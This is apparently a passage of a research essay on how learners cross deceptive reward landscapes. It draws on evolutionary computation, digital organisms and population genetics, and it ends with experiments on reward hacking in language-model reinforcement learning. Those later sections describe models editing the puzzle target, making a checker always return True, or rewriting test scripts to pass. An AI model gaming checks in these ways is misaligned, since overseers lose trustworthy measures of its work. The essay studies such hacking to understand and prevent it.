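A language model is in between, since each token it writes can depend on the earlier ones. It could learn to finish 1111 with another 1 without learning to write ones elsewhere. But if it starts by writing bits at random, strings that begin with 1 earn an average reward of 1.375 and strings that begin with 0 earn 2, so training also discourages it from writing the 1 that begins the best string.

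The univariate marginal distribution algorithm, from evolutionary computation, is closely related to the policy with one probability per bit. It samples many strings, keeps the best, and sets each bit's probability to the frequency of 1s at that position among them. *On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (2019) cites a case in which the algorithm gets stuck on a series of five-bit traps, and argues that it also fails on a milder problem. In that problem, the string is read in pairs from left to right. It earns two points for each 11 before the first pair that isn't 11, and one more point if that pair is 00.

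Doerr and Krejca (2020) traced the second failure to samples that were too small (*The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*). With larger samples, random fluctuations no longer fix the bits too early, and the algorithm needs on the order of n² log n evaluations to solve the problem. The best guarantee for classic evolutionary algorithms is on the order of n³. Larger samples can therefore overcome mild deception, but they would not have helped in the policy calculation above, where the averages were already exact.

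### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley built a deceptive problem that is easy to see from above. A simulated robot has to drive through a maze within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more show the general direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT breeds the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections.

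The ordinary reward was a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. In the hard maze, a dead-end passage runs close to the goal, while the route that reaches it first leads away. A robot that finishes at the end of the passage scores well, and its descendants must score worse before any can score better.

The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It rewards a robot for ending somewhere that few others have ended. If μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest final positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier unusual robots, the novelty score of a robot x is

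ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k,

where dist is the squared distance. A robot stuck in the same corner as 15 others scores close to zero. One that ends 50 units from everyone else scores at least 2,500, whether or not it is closer to the goal. Once robots have filled the dead end, ending there earns little, so selection favors robots that find the way out.

Each method had 40 runs, with up to 250,000 robots in each. In the hard maze, the distance reward produced a successful robot in 3 runs and novelty search in 39. Selecting parents at random succeeded in 4, so the distance reward was no better than no reward. In an easier maze, the distance reward and novelty search both succeeded in every run, but the distance reward took about three times as many attempts.

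The same researchers also evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. When the reward was distance traveled, many runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. These robots averaged 2.88 meters and the best walked 6.8 meters, while those evolved with novelty search averaged 4.04 meters and the best walked 13.7 meters. Falling forward as far as possible earns more reward than an early, unsteady attempt at a stride, so the distance reward tends to eliminate the movements that walking needs.

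Novelty search replaces the original reward with one for every new behavior, including steps that the original reward penalized, so it doesn't show that a learner can do without rewarded steps.

### Searching for surprise

In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) tested surprise search, a variation of novelty search, on harder mazes. Surprise search groups the robots' final positions into clusters and predicts where robots will end next by extending each cluster's movement between the last two generations in a straight line. It then rewards robots for ending far from these predictions. Unlike novelty search, it can reward a return to a place that robots visited long ago.

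The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100 in the two hardest mazes.

| Search method | Very hard maze | Extremely hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 85 | 48 |
| Surprise search | 99 | 67 |
| Surprise search without prediction | 88 | 39 |
| Surprise search with random predictions | 0 | 0 |

The version without prediction rewards distance from the current clusters, so the predictions seem to contribute something. Surprise search's lead over novelty search is less certain, because the researchers tuned both methods to each maze and tried about four times as many settings for surprise search. The failure of the distance reward is much clearer. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) found it again with a different kind of neural network, in 50 runs of the hard maze with each method. The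 distance reward never succeeded, novelty search succeeded 23 times, and scattering small rewards at random over the maze, each available only to the first robot to reach it, succeeded 35 times.

### Do the steps resemble the goal?

Rewarding closeness to a goal assumes that the steps toward it look more and more like the goal. Stanley and Lehman argue from such results that this is rarely true for ambitious goals. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) add that the more ambitious the objective, the less its reward helps guide the search. In their view, a search should collect interesting behaviors for their own sake, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will lead to something valuable.

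The Picbreeder skull is weaker evidence for this than it looks. People bred it without trying to make a skull, while the automated runs had to reproduce one particular picture. The comparison shows that open-ended selection finds something worthwhile, which is easier than finding a result chosen in advance.

A training run goes wrong if it reaches any reward exploit, so when there are many possible exploits, the chance of reaching at least one can be high even if each one is unlikely.

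The thesis also doesn't fit every ambitious goal. When a task repeats one skill many times, the steps resemble the goal. Three-digit multiplication looks much like nine-digit multiplication, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, practice on shorter numbers helped the models multiply longer ones. The steps are less likely to resemble the goal when the solution requires a new method that is worse than the old one until it is complete, as with the five date modules.

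### Where novelty search stops working

The maze's walls are important. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could drive off into empty space and keep reaching new places without learning to navigate. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the distance reward in only 2. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, acknowledge that novelty search can get lost in very large spaces. They let a person pick promising robots and run short novelty searches from them, which solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

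The space of possible texts is far larger than any maze, so a language model rewarded for novelty could keep earning reward indefinitely by writing new nonsense, unless someone defines which differences count as novel.

That definition is a second weakness, because it brings in human knowledge. Herel and colleagues object that novelty search requires "a certain degree of supervision" to decide how different two behaviors are. In the maze, comparing final positions works well because the task is to reach a position. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and successes in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. The measure must therefore distinguish the steps that matter, but it can also include more detail. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route worked about as well as recording only the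 last. Herel and colleagues' scattered rewards also depend on a human choice, because the researchers decided to spread them over locations.

A third objection is that many problems are hardly deceptive. The mazes above were designed to mislead. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes automatically and ran each method 50 times on each. Novelty search succeeded more often than the distance reward in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. Researchers in evolutionary computation have disagreed about the importance of deception since the early 1990s. Whitley concluded in 1991 that only deceptive problems are challenging, while some others say the field overrates deception. A developer can't assume that a new task is deceptive or that it isn't. Counting failed runs isn't enough to tell, because sparse rewards also cause failures.

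### Returning before exploring

An algorithm can also keep the original reward and change where its attempts begin. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced one such algorithm, Go-Explore, in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. It addresses two faults of ordinary exploration: the learner loses track of promising places it has visited, and its random actions keep it from getting back to them. If reaching a place takes 100 correct steps and the learner replaces 5% of its steps with wrong ones, it gets back only about once in 170 attempts.

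Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones together. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there with random actions. In a video game, the simplest way to return is to reload a saved state. Go-Explore adds new situations to the archive, along with better routes to old ones. It keeps low-scoring situations even after finding higher-scoring ones, so it can still explore from them if the higher-scoring ones lead to a dead end.

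This produces a sequence of actions that may work only once, so a second phase trains a policy to repeat it reliably despite random disturbances. Training starts near the end of the recorded route and works backward, like the backward curriculum for the combination lock.

Go-Explore's main results, from 2018 to 2020, were on Atari games where earlier reinforcement learning had done poorly. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must find keys and cross many rooms before scoring much, Ecoffet and colleagues reported an average of 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm. In Pitfall, Go-Explore scored 6,954, while earlier algorithms had scored nothing under the same test conditions. These runs grouped situations by shrinking the screen image. Grouping them instead by room, position, level and keys raised the average in Montezuma's Revenge to 1,731,645, above the human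 record of 1.2 million. As with novelty search, much of the success depended on a person knowing which differences between situations mattered.

The researchers say existing algorithms could already play 44 of the 55 games adequately, which supports the view that severe exploration problems are a minority. The 11 difficult games mixed sparse and deceptive rewards, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from escaping deception.

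Training a language model on prefixes of solutions returns it to text that a person or an earlier search has already found useful. Researchers have since kept archives of agents that modify their own code. Standard training has no such archive. Each rollout starts from the original prompt, and the policy produces an abandoned approach less and less often.

### Which side of the valley the exploit is on

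Whether a landscape is deceptive does not depend on what the developer wants. *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* pairs the five-bit trap with its mirror image, in which 00000 scores 5 and every other string scores one less than its number of ones. In the mirror image, improvements lead to 11111 even though the best string is 00000.

Suppose rewriting a test script takes five separate edits, each represented by a 1 in the original trap. Honest work scores 4, the complete rewrite scores 5, and a partial rewrite scores less than either because it crashes some of the tests. Training then makes each edit rarer, so the valley protects against this exploit better than a flat gap would.

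But the protection depends on partial rewrites scoring less than honest work. Suppose the developer makes the test runner more robust by having it ignore a damaged script and use a clean copy until all five edits are in place. Partial rewrites now score 4, the same as honest work. For a policy that makes each edit independently with probability q, the average score becomes 4 + q⁵, and exact training raises q from any starting value above zero. If the edits are rare at first, q may rise too slowly to matter within a real run, but training no longer works against the exploit.

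Honest behavior can also be on the far side of the valley. In the bug-finding task from *Honesty Is a Race*, suppose bluffing that a program is correct earns 0.4 on average, an unskilled search for a bug earns 0.1, and a skilled search would earn 0.9. Skilled search is the best strategy, but a model that switches from bluffing to searching loses 0.3 at first.

The developer could remove this valley by starting with bugs that the model finds more than 40% of the time, so that searching earns more reward than bluffing from the beginning. Rewarding variety might also get the model to stop bluffing, but it would reward the first partial edits to a test script, since those are new too.

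## Crossing a gap when the steps earn nothing

Rewarding variety, or making an honest search for bugs worthwhile from the start, can get a learner across a valley because the intermediate steps then earn reward. The necessity claim is that a learner can't cross without such rewards. Evolving computer programs are a good test of this claim because researchers can remove the reward for an intermediate step and trace every ancestor of a successful program.

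### Nine logic functions

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, ran this test in Avida, where "digital organisms" are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The original organism made an average of 0.225 errors per copy.

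An organism could speed itself up by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The simplest, NOT, turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The hardest, EQU, writes a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ, and an organism earned no reward if it got a single bit wrong. Organisms had to build each function from one logic instruction, nand, which returns 0 only if both inputs are 1. The reward depended on how many nand operations the function needed.

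| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Energy supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism earned each reward only once, and the rewards multiplied each other. An organism that performed all eight simpler functions had about a million times the basic energy supply, and adding EQU would still multiply that by 32. Unlike an early exploit that already earns full reward, success at the simpler functions therefore didn't weaken the pressure toward EQU.

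When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 did, although these populations tried more different programs (an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million). Rewarding the simpler functions therefore made a very large difference. EQU may still have been reachable without those rewards, since zero successes in 50 populations is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per population.

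The researchers then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations. That is 34%, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The successful lineages from the first experiment also shared no required step. Just before EQU appeared, their organisms could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each of the eight was missing from at least one lineage.

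So EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were rewarded, but no particular one was necessary. It is unclear how many rewards were needed, since the experiment did not test removing three to seven of them. If exploits develop similarly, a developer who stops rewarding one suspected stepping stone may do little to prevent the exploit, because other behaviors can also lead to it.

Even reaching the first rewarded function required crossing a gap, because no single change to the original organism could produce NOT or NAND. A lineage had to accumulate several changes before it earned any reward.

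### Harmful steps on successful lineages

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage, counting a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference to it and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

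One of those two destroyed the NAND function at step 110, and the next step produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful change in the new organism, EQU disappeared, so EQU had depended on it. Losing NAND halved the organism's energy supply. The reward for EQU then multiplied the supply by 32, but the same step destroyed AND, which divided it by four. Ignoring any effect on copying, the two steps together quadrupled the energy supply.

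A harmful step came immediately before EQU in five of the 23 successful lineages, and in three of them EQU depended on that step. These three lineages are counterexamples to the necessity claim if it means that every step must be rewarded. But the fitness valleys they crossed were short, and rewarded functions had already supplied most of what EQU needed.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find harmful steps less surprising than they may look, because harmful mutations can spread without contributing anything. In a population of only 3,600, some spread by random drift. Others spread by hitchhiking. Avida's organisms reproduce without sex, so a harmful mutation stays in the same program as a helpful one and spreads with it.

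For the cases in which it does contribute, they give a rough rate. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by δ. It lasts about 1/δ generations, during which a second mutation may arise at rate μ₂ and make the combination beneficial. Such pairs then become established at a rate of about

μ₁μ₂/δ,

compared with about μ₁ for a single helpful mutation. In Avida, a given instruction changed into a given other instruction about once in 10,000 copies. If the first change halves fitness, a population of 3,600 should find a given pair about once in 14,000 generations, or roughly once per run. A single helpful change of the same kind would arise every three generations. Barton and Zuidema add that most real organisms mutate too slowly at each site for such pairs to be likely.

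Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) directly tested whether harmful steps matter in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*. They blocked harmful mutations in some populations of digital organisms but not others. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations let them cross otherwise impassable fitness valleys. These mutations were extremely rare, and Covert wrote in a blog post that nobody can predict which harmful mutations will be useful.

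Harmful mutations don't always remain harmful, either. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (*From Bad to Good*, 2006) simulated populations of RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as helpful ones, without holding back progress. This was partly because many of them became beneficial while still spreading.

### How fast a population crosses a valley

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, worked out how long such crossings take. In the simplest case, two mutations together raise fitness by s, while the first alone is neutral or lowers it by δ. The population has N members, and the first and second mutations arise at rates μ₀ and μ₁.

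If the first mutation is neutral, its carriers multiply or die out by luck. A new line of descent survives for T generations with a probability of about 1/T, and if it does, it has about T members. That gives it about T² chances to acquire the second mutation. A newly formed double mutant survives its own early bad luck with a probability of about s, so a line is likely to succeed once T² reaches 1/(μ₁s). The chance of lasting that long is about

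√(μ₁s).

If the first mutation is harmful, its line almost never grows beyond 1/δ members. It reaches that size with a probability of about δ and then has about 1/δ² chances to acquire the second mutation. Multiplying these by μ₁s gives a chance of success of about

μ₁s/δ.

This second formula applies only if δ is greater than √(μ₁s). A smaller δ makes almost no difference, because the line succeeds or dies out before selection has much effect.

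Suppose a population has 100,000 members, each of two mutations arises once in a million births, and having both raises fitness by 1%. The first mutation then appears about once every ten generations.

| Route to the pair | Chance that one carrier of the first mutation leads to success | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| First mutation neutral | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| First mutation costs 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million |
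| First mutation costs 10% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 million |
| Both mutations in the same birth | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 billion |

A single mutation with a 1% advantage would become established after about 1,000 generations, so the neutral route takes 100 times as long as a rewarded step. But the neutral route is still 10,000 times faster than waiting for both mutations to occur at once. An unrewarded step can therefore help a great deal if something preserves it until the next one occurs.

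In a small population, with N below about 1/√(μ₁s) (10,000 in this example), a neutral first mutation usually has to spread through the whole population by chance before the second arrives. It does so with probability 1/N. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) shows that dividing a large population into small groups with occasional migration can speed up a crossing. The speedup is significant only if each group is small enough for the first mutation to take over by chance. The first group to cross can then spread the result to the others through migration.

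### Ways around a valley

Evolution can go around some apparent valleys. Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, studied four positions in GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives 160,000 variants. A direct path between two variants changes each position at most once, straight to its final amino acid. Many direct paths were blocked because two changes that helped together did harm separately. Evolution could often get past the block by taking an indirect path, which adds a mutation and later removes or replaces it.

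This is plausible because a variant has 76 neighbors that differ at one position, and at most four of them are useful steps on a direct path. Every step on an indirect path can raise fitness, so these results don't contradict the necessity claim. But they do mean that a drop in reward along the obvious route is weak evidence that a strategy is out of reach.

Changing the reward can also remove a valley. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, started from an organism that could already perform EQU and rewarded it for performing EQU as often as possible. In half of 200 populations, they also penalized AND, which used some of the same instructions. The populations with the penalty ended up performing EQU an average of 343 times per lifetime, compared with 261 in the others. They were also fitter when measured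 without the penalty.

In the 46 populations where the researchers could measure the step that lost AND, that step was always beneficial under the penalty, but without the penalty it would have been harmful in 32 of them. The populations kept the benefit after the penalty was gone. Training on a changing reward could have the same effect, whether or not the developer wants it.

### Moving solutions between problems

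POET, a system that Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, produces such changes in reward automatically. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, one walker per course. It creates new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. From time to time it tries walkers on each other's courses, and it replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

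In one example, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling with one knee down. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved that copy back to flat ground, it outperformed the original walker. Learning to stand on flat ground alone might have slowed the walker at first, whereas standing earned a reward immediately on the course with stumps. POET also solved courses that direct training from scratch could not.

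A transfer like this gets a solution out of a local optimum without rewarding a worse step on the original flat course. The steps earn rewards on a different problem. Someone who looked only at the flat course would see the solution jump past lower-scoring strategies to a better one.

### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps weak solutions to the same problem. It repeatedly rewrites a coding agent, which is the set of instructions and tools that let a language model edit software. The model itself stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. New agents join the archive if they can still edit code, even if they score worse than their parents.

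The choice of parent favors high scores without ruling out low ones. An agent that solves a share α of the tasks and already has n working offspring gets a weight of

1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of an agent that solves 20% and also has none. Once the better agent has ten working offspring, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's if that agent still has none. The search therefore keeps returning to agents with few working offspring.

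On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Some other versions of the search did worse:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

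Polyglot contains tasks in several programming languages, and the starting agent scored 14.0% on the subset in the table. The version without an archive is a weak comparison because it kept building on its latest agent even when that agent was worse than its parent. A search that always starts from the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it reached 39.7%. The remaining difference of about ten points suggests that agents scoring below the best one were useful stepping stones.

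In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two new agents (at rounds 4 and 56) scored below their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. Some of each drop may be measurement error, since the system tested most agents on at most 60 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for an agent that solves 40% of them. Repeated runs on Polyglot gave similar results (an average of 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points), so the gain there did not come from a single lucky run.

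If the dips were real, this is a true crossing, because the benchmark gave the weaker agents no reward for what their descendants would achieve. The archive kept them, and its weighting occasionally gave them a chance to produce something better.

### Why a rollout has no descendants

Rewards change the probabilities of a gradient-trained policy's behaviors much as selection changes the frequencies of genes in a population, and a batch of rollouts resembles a generation. But an organism that has made half of a two-part change passes that half to its descendants, which then need only the other half. A rollout that makes half of the change has no descendants to inherit it, and if the rollout scores below average, the update makes that half less likely.

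The policy must produce both halves in the same rollout unless something else preserves the first half. This case corresponds to the last row of the valley-crossing table, where the wait was 10,000 times longer than with a neutral intermediate. Population results therefore overstate what a single policy can do on its own.

A developer can add some of what a standard run lacks. Saving old versions of a model and restarting training from several of them creates an archive, and running many experiments and continuing the best ones selects from a population. Even without these additions, a standard run has four features that may help it cross a gap.

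### Sampling noise

Suppose a coding model passes a task half the time, and a certain habit doesn't affect its chances. In a group of eight rollouts, four pass, including the only one that shows the habit. That rollout's advantage is +0.5, so the update makes the habit more common. The next rollout with the habit may fail, which would make the habit less common. The habit's probability therefore drifts randomly, like the frequency of a neutral mutation. It may drift far enough for the next step to become likely, and the model would then have crossed the gap even though the habit earns nothing on average.

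A slightly harmful habit can also become more or less common by chance. If it lowers the pass rate from 50% to 40%, the difference exceeds its standard error only after about 25 rollouts with the habit. If it lowers the rate by one percentage point, that takes about 2,500 rollouts. Selection barely affects the habit while few rollouts contain it, just as it barely affects a harmful mutation while few copies exist.

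But a rare habit appears in few rollouts, so chance also changes its frequency slowly. Larger batches reduce this noise, and it disappears when all rollouts in a group pass or all fail. In the population model of *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, random differences in fitness sped up valley crossing when they persisted over several generations, but luck in one rollout doesn't carry over to the next. Noise can also do harm, since Mei and colleagues showed that sampled updates can settle permanently on a bad action.

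### Entropy bonuses

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are, and some developers add a bonus for it so that the policy keeps trying different things. This bonus is separate from the task's reward, and it rewards an intermediate behavior for being uncommon, regardless of what the behavior leads to.

The five-bit trap shows how little that may help. There, training lowered q, the probability of writing each bit as a 1, from 0.5 toward zero and so away from the best string, 11111. With an entropy bonus of τ per natural unit of entropy added to its average score, the policy maximizes

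4 − 5q + 6q⁵ + 5τH(q),

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of one bit. At τ = 1, which is a strong bonus here, training from q = 0.5 stops at about q = 0.28. The policy continues to write 11111 in about 0.16% of attempts, compared with 3% at the start, so the best string becomes much rarer but doesn't disappear.

A stronger entropy bonus wouldn't get this policy across the valley. At q = 0.5 the entropy is at its maximum, so the bonus has zero slope, while the score still falls as q rises. Exact training from that point therefore lowers q for any positive τ. The bonus preserves variety, which gives a learner more chances to find a rare strategy, but the learner still needs some reward for moving toward it.

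### Many tasks at once

Most language models train on many tasks, and a habit that lowers reward on one may raise it on another. Suppose that writing extra tests lowers a model's pass rate by 2 percentage points on 80% of its tasks, because it uses up space, and raises it by 20 points on the rest. The average effect is a gain of 2.4 points. If the model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of task, it will learn to write extra tests even on those where doing so lowers reward.

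This works like POET's transfers and the simpler functions in Avida, because the step earns its reward elsewhere. One task's reward landscape may contain a valley that the mixture of tasks lacks. A model that can tell the tasks apart may eventually learn to use the habit only in tasks that reward it, but by then it may have found the next step.

### Shared parameters

A habit can spread even if it doesn't increase reward on any task, because updates that reinforce one behavior can also change another. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, with shared parameters in place of a shared genome.

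In the update for a single choice, each behavior's own push is its probability times its advantage. A harmful habit that appears in one rollout in 1,000 and has an advantage of −0.1 therefore has a push of −0.0001. Suppose another behavior appears in 30% of rollouts with an advantage of +0.2, for a push of +0.06. If only 1% of that push carries over to the habit, it contributes +0.0006, which is six times as large as the push against the habit, so the habit becomes more common.

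The push against the habit grows as the habit spreads. If nothing else changed, it would balance the carryover when the habit reached about 0.6% of rollouts. A neutral habit would face no such push. The carryover also fades once the other behavior is so common that it no longer has an advantage, and it can be negative, as it was for some of the exploits that Li and colleagues studied.

Rewarding one behavior can make a related stepping stone more common, even if the stepping stone never scores above average itself. If it becomes six times as common, the next step can become about six times as likely, although neither has earned any reward yet. The claim that rewarded stepping stones are necessary fails if it requires each step to earn its own reward, but it is more defensible if it allows a step to spread because a related behavior is rewarded.

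## Experiments on how reward exploits are reached

Whether rewarding one behavior makes a related exploit likely in practice is a question for experiments that count exploits before, during and after training.

### Inherited, amplified and newly found exploits

A coding model might pass its tests honestly in 10% of rollouts and by cheating in 1%, so that one pass in 11 is a cheat. If training raises the pass rate to 99% and one pass in 11 is still a cheat, the model has inherited the exploit. Cheating is then nine times as common, but only because training made all passing responses more common. If six passes in ten are cheats after training, training has amplified the exploit, making it more common relative to honest passes.

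An exploit is newly found if sampling from the starting policy would probably never have produced it within the run's budget. Something during training must have made it more likely.

Before training, a developer can estimate the rate of an inherited exploit by sampling the starting model and checking how the passing samples passed. The developer can also see from these samples which exploits training might amplify, though not by how much. Exploits that the model first finds during training will not appear in them.

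### An exploit one edit away

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied exploits that need almost no preparation. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in two short Python files. One file has some numbers (such as 6, 83, 96 and 10), a target (such as 57), and a blank for an expression that uses each number once. The other contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns its own version of both files and earns a reward if the check passes.

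A model that can't solve the puzzle can therefore change the target or make the check always return True. Either exploit takes only a small edit because the model has to write out both files anyway. The researchers also scored each expression against the original puzzle. They kept this score out of training and used it to identify every hack.

Even with the exploits this close to the models' starting behavior, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters, got better at the puzzle instead. Each run drew at most 160,000 rollouts, so a hack with a fixed probability of one in a million per rollout would have had at most a 15% chance of appearing at all. The two models that hacked probably had a much higher probability of hacking than that at the start.

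The researchers then made the exploit easier to reach for the six models that had not hacked. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned these models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed its own check, a common way to filter such data, and about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) were hacks.

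After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked almost never. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely token and 85.0% when it sampled normally. The rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B's earlier training may have differed in some relevant way, but they didn't test this.

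Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a behavior about as often as it appears in the examples. If a model hacks in 1.2% of rollouts, the exploit is at a distance of 1.9, and about 9% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one hack. Reinforcement learning then only has to amplify a behavior the model already produces. In a further run that supports this explanation, the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles.

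### How many bad examples it takes

The researchers gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models given a larger share of hacks started hacking earlier. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40% when 5% of the examples were hacks. With larger shares, both reached 45% to 52%.

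For Llama-3.2-3B, the proportion of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. The model's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after training on only 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger dataset contained far more honest solutions, which would have made the model less likely to hack at the start of reinforcement learning.

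Honest examples can also reduce hacking in a model that would hack without fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time with no fine-tuning, compared with about 19% after fine-tuning on examples of which 5% were hacks. The other 95% probably made honest solutions common enough to compete with hacks. One figure was measured after training and the other during it, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

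The two models also used different hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, without fine-tuning, always changed the puzzle, usually just the target. In one attempt it tried several sums, failed to reach 57, and submitted a sum of 175 with the target changed to 175. Changing the target is only a small step from submitting a wrong answer, which may be why the model found this hack without help. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been shown examples of o4-mini's hacks, almost always replaced the check. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

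In the models that hacked, hacking rose sharply when honest success stopped improving, and in some of them honest success then fell. This may be because a single hack in a group of eight has an advantage of +0.875 if the other seven rollouts fail, but zero if they succeed honestly. Training therefore reinforces hacking mainly on puzzles the model can't solve, but the effect can spread to the other puzzles through shared parameters.

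### Pressure from other tasks

Replacing the check works on every puzzle, but many exploits work on only a few tasks. When a model tries those exploits on other tasks, they fail, and training makes them less likely. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters.

The researchers used a tiny network with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Every answer was a two-digit string, so they could compute the exact probability of all 100 possible answers to each problem. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. In one version each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in another all 64 shared the same one. The checker's error rate was therefore the same in both versions.

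At the start, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the responses that the checker accepted. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this average fell to 2.5% after training, and the network's true accuracy was 97.4%. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the average rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let V be the pass rate, and let u be the share of problems on which the checker accepts a particular wrong answer. The answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the network gives this answer equally often on every problem, and each update affects all problems equally, the average push on the answer is proportional to

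u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

At a pass rate of 50%, an answer accepted on one problem in 64 gets a push of −0.48, and one accepted on every problem gets +0.5. As the pass rate rises, fewer exploits get a positive push. An answer accepted on 70% of the problems becomes more common until the pass rate exceeds 70%, then becomes less common. An answer accepted on every problem never gets a negative push.

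To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems accepting the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. When all 64 accepted it, the separate copies reduced the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points.

The average of 16.0% for the fully shared wrong answer is uncertain because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. The median was 11%, slightly below the starting rate. With a learning rate three times as high, this answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At still higher learning rates, even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common, and accuracy collapsed. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training converged, but whether hacking ended above its starting level depended on the size of the updates.

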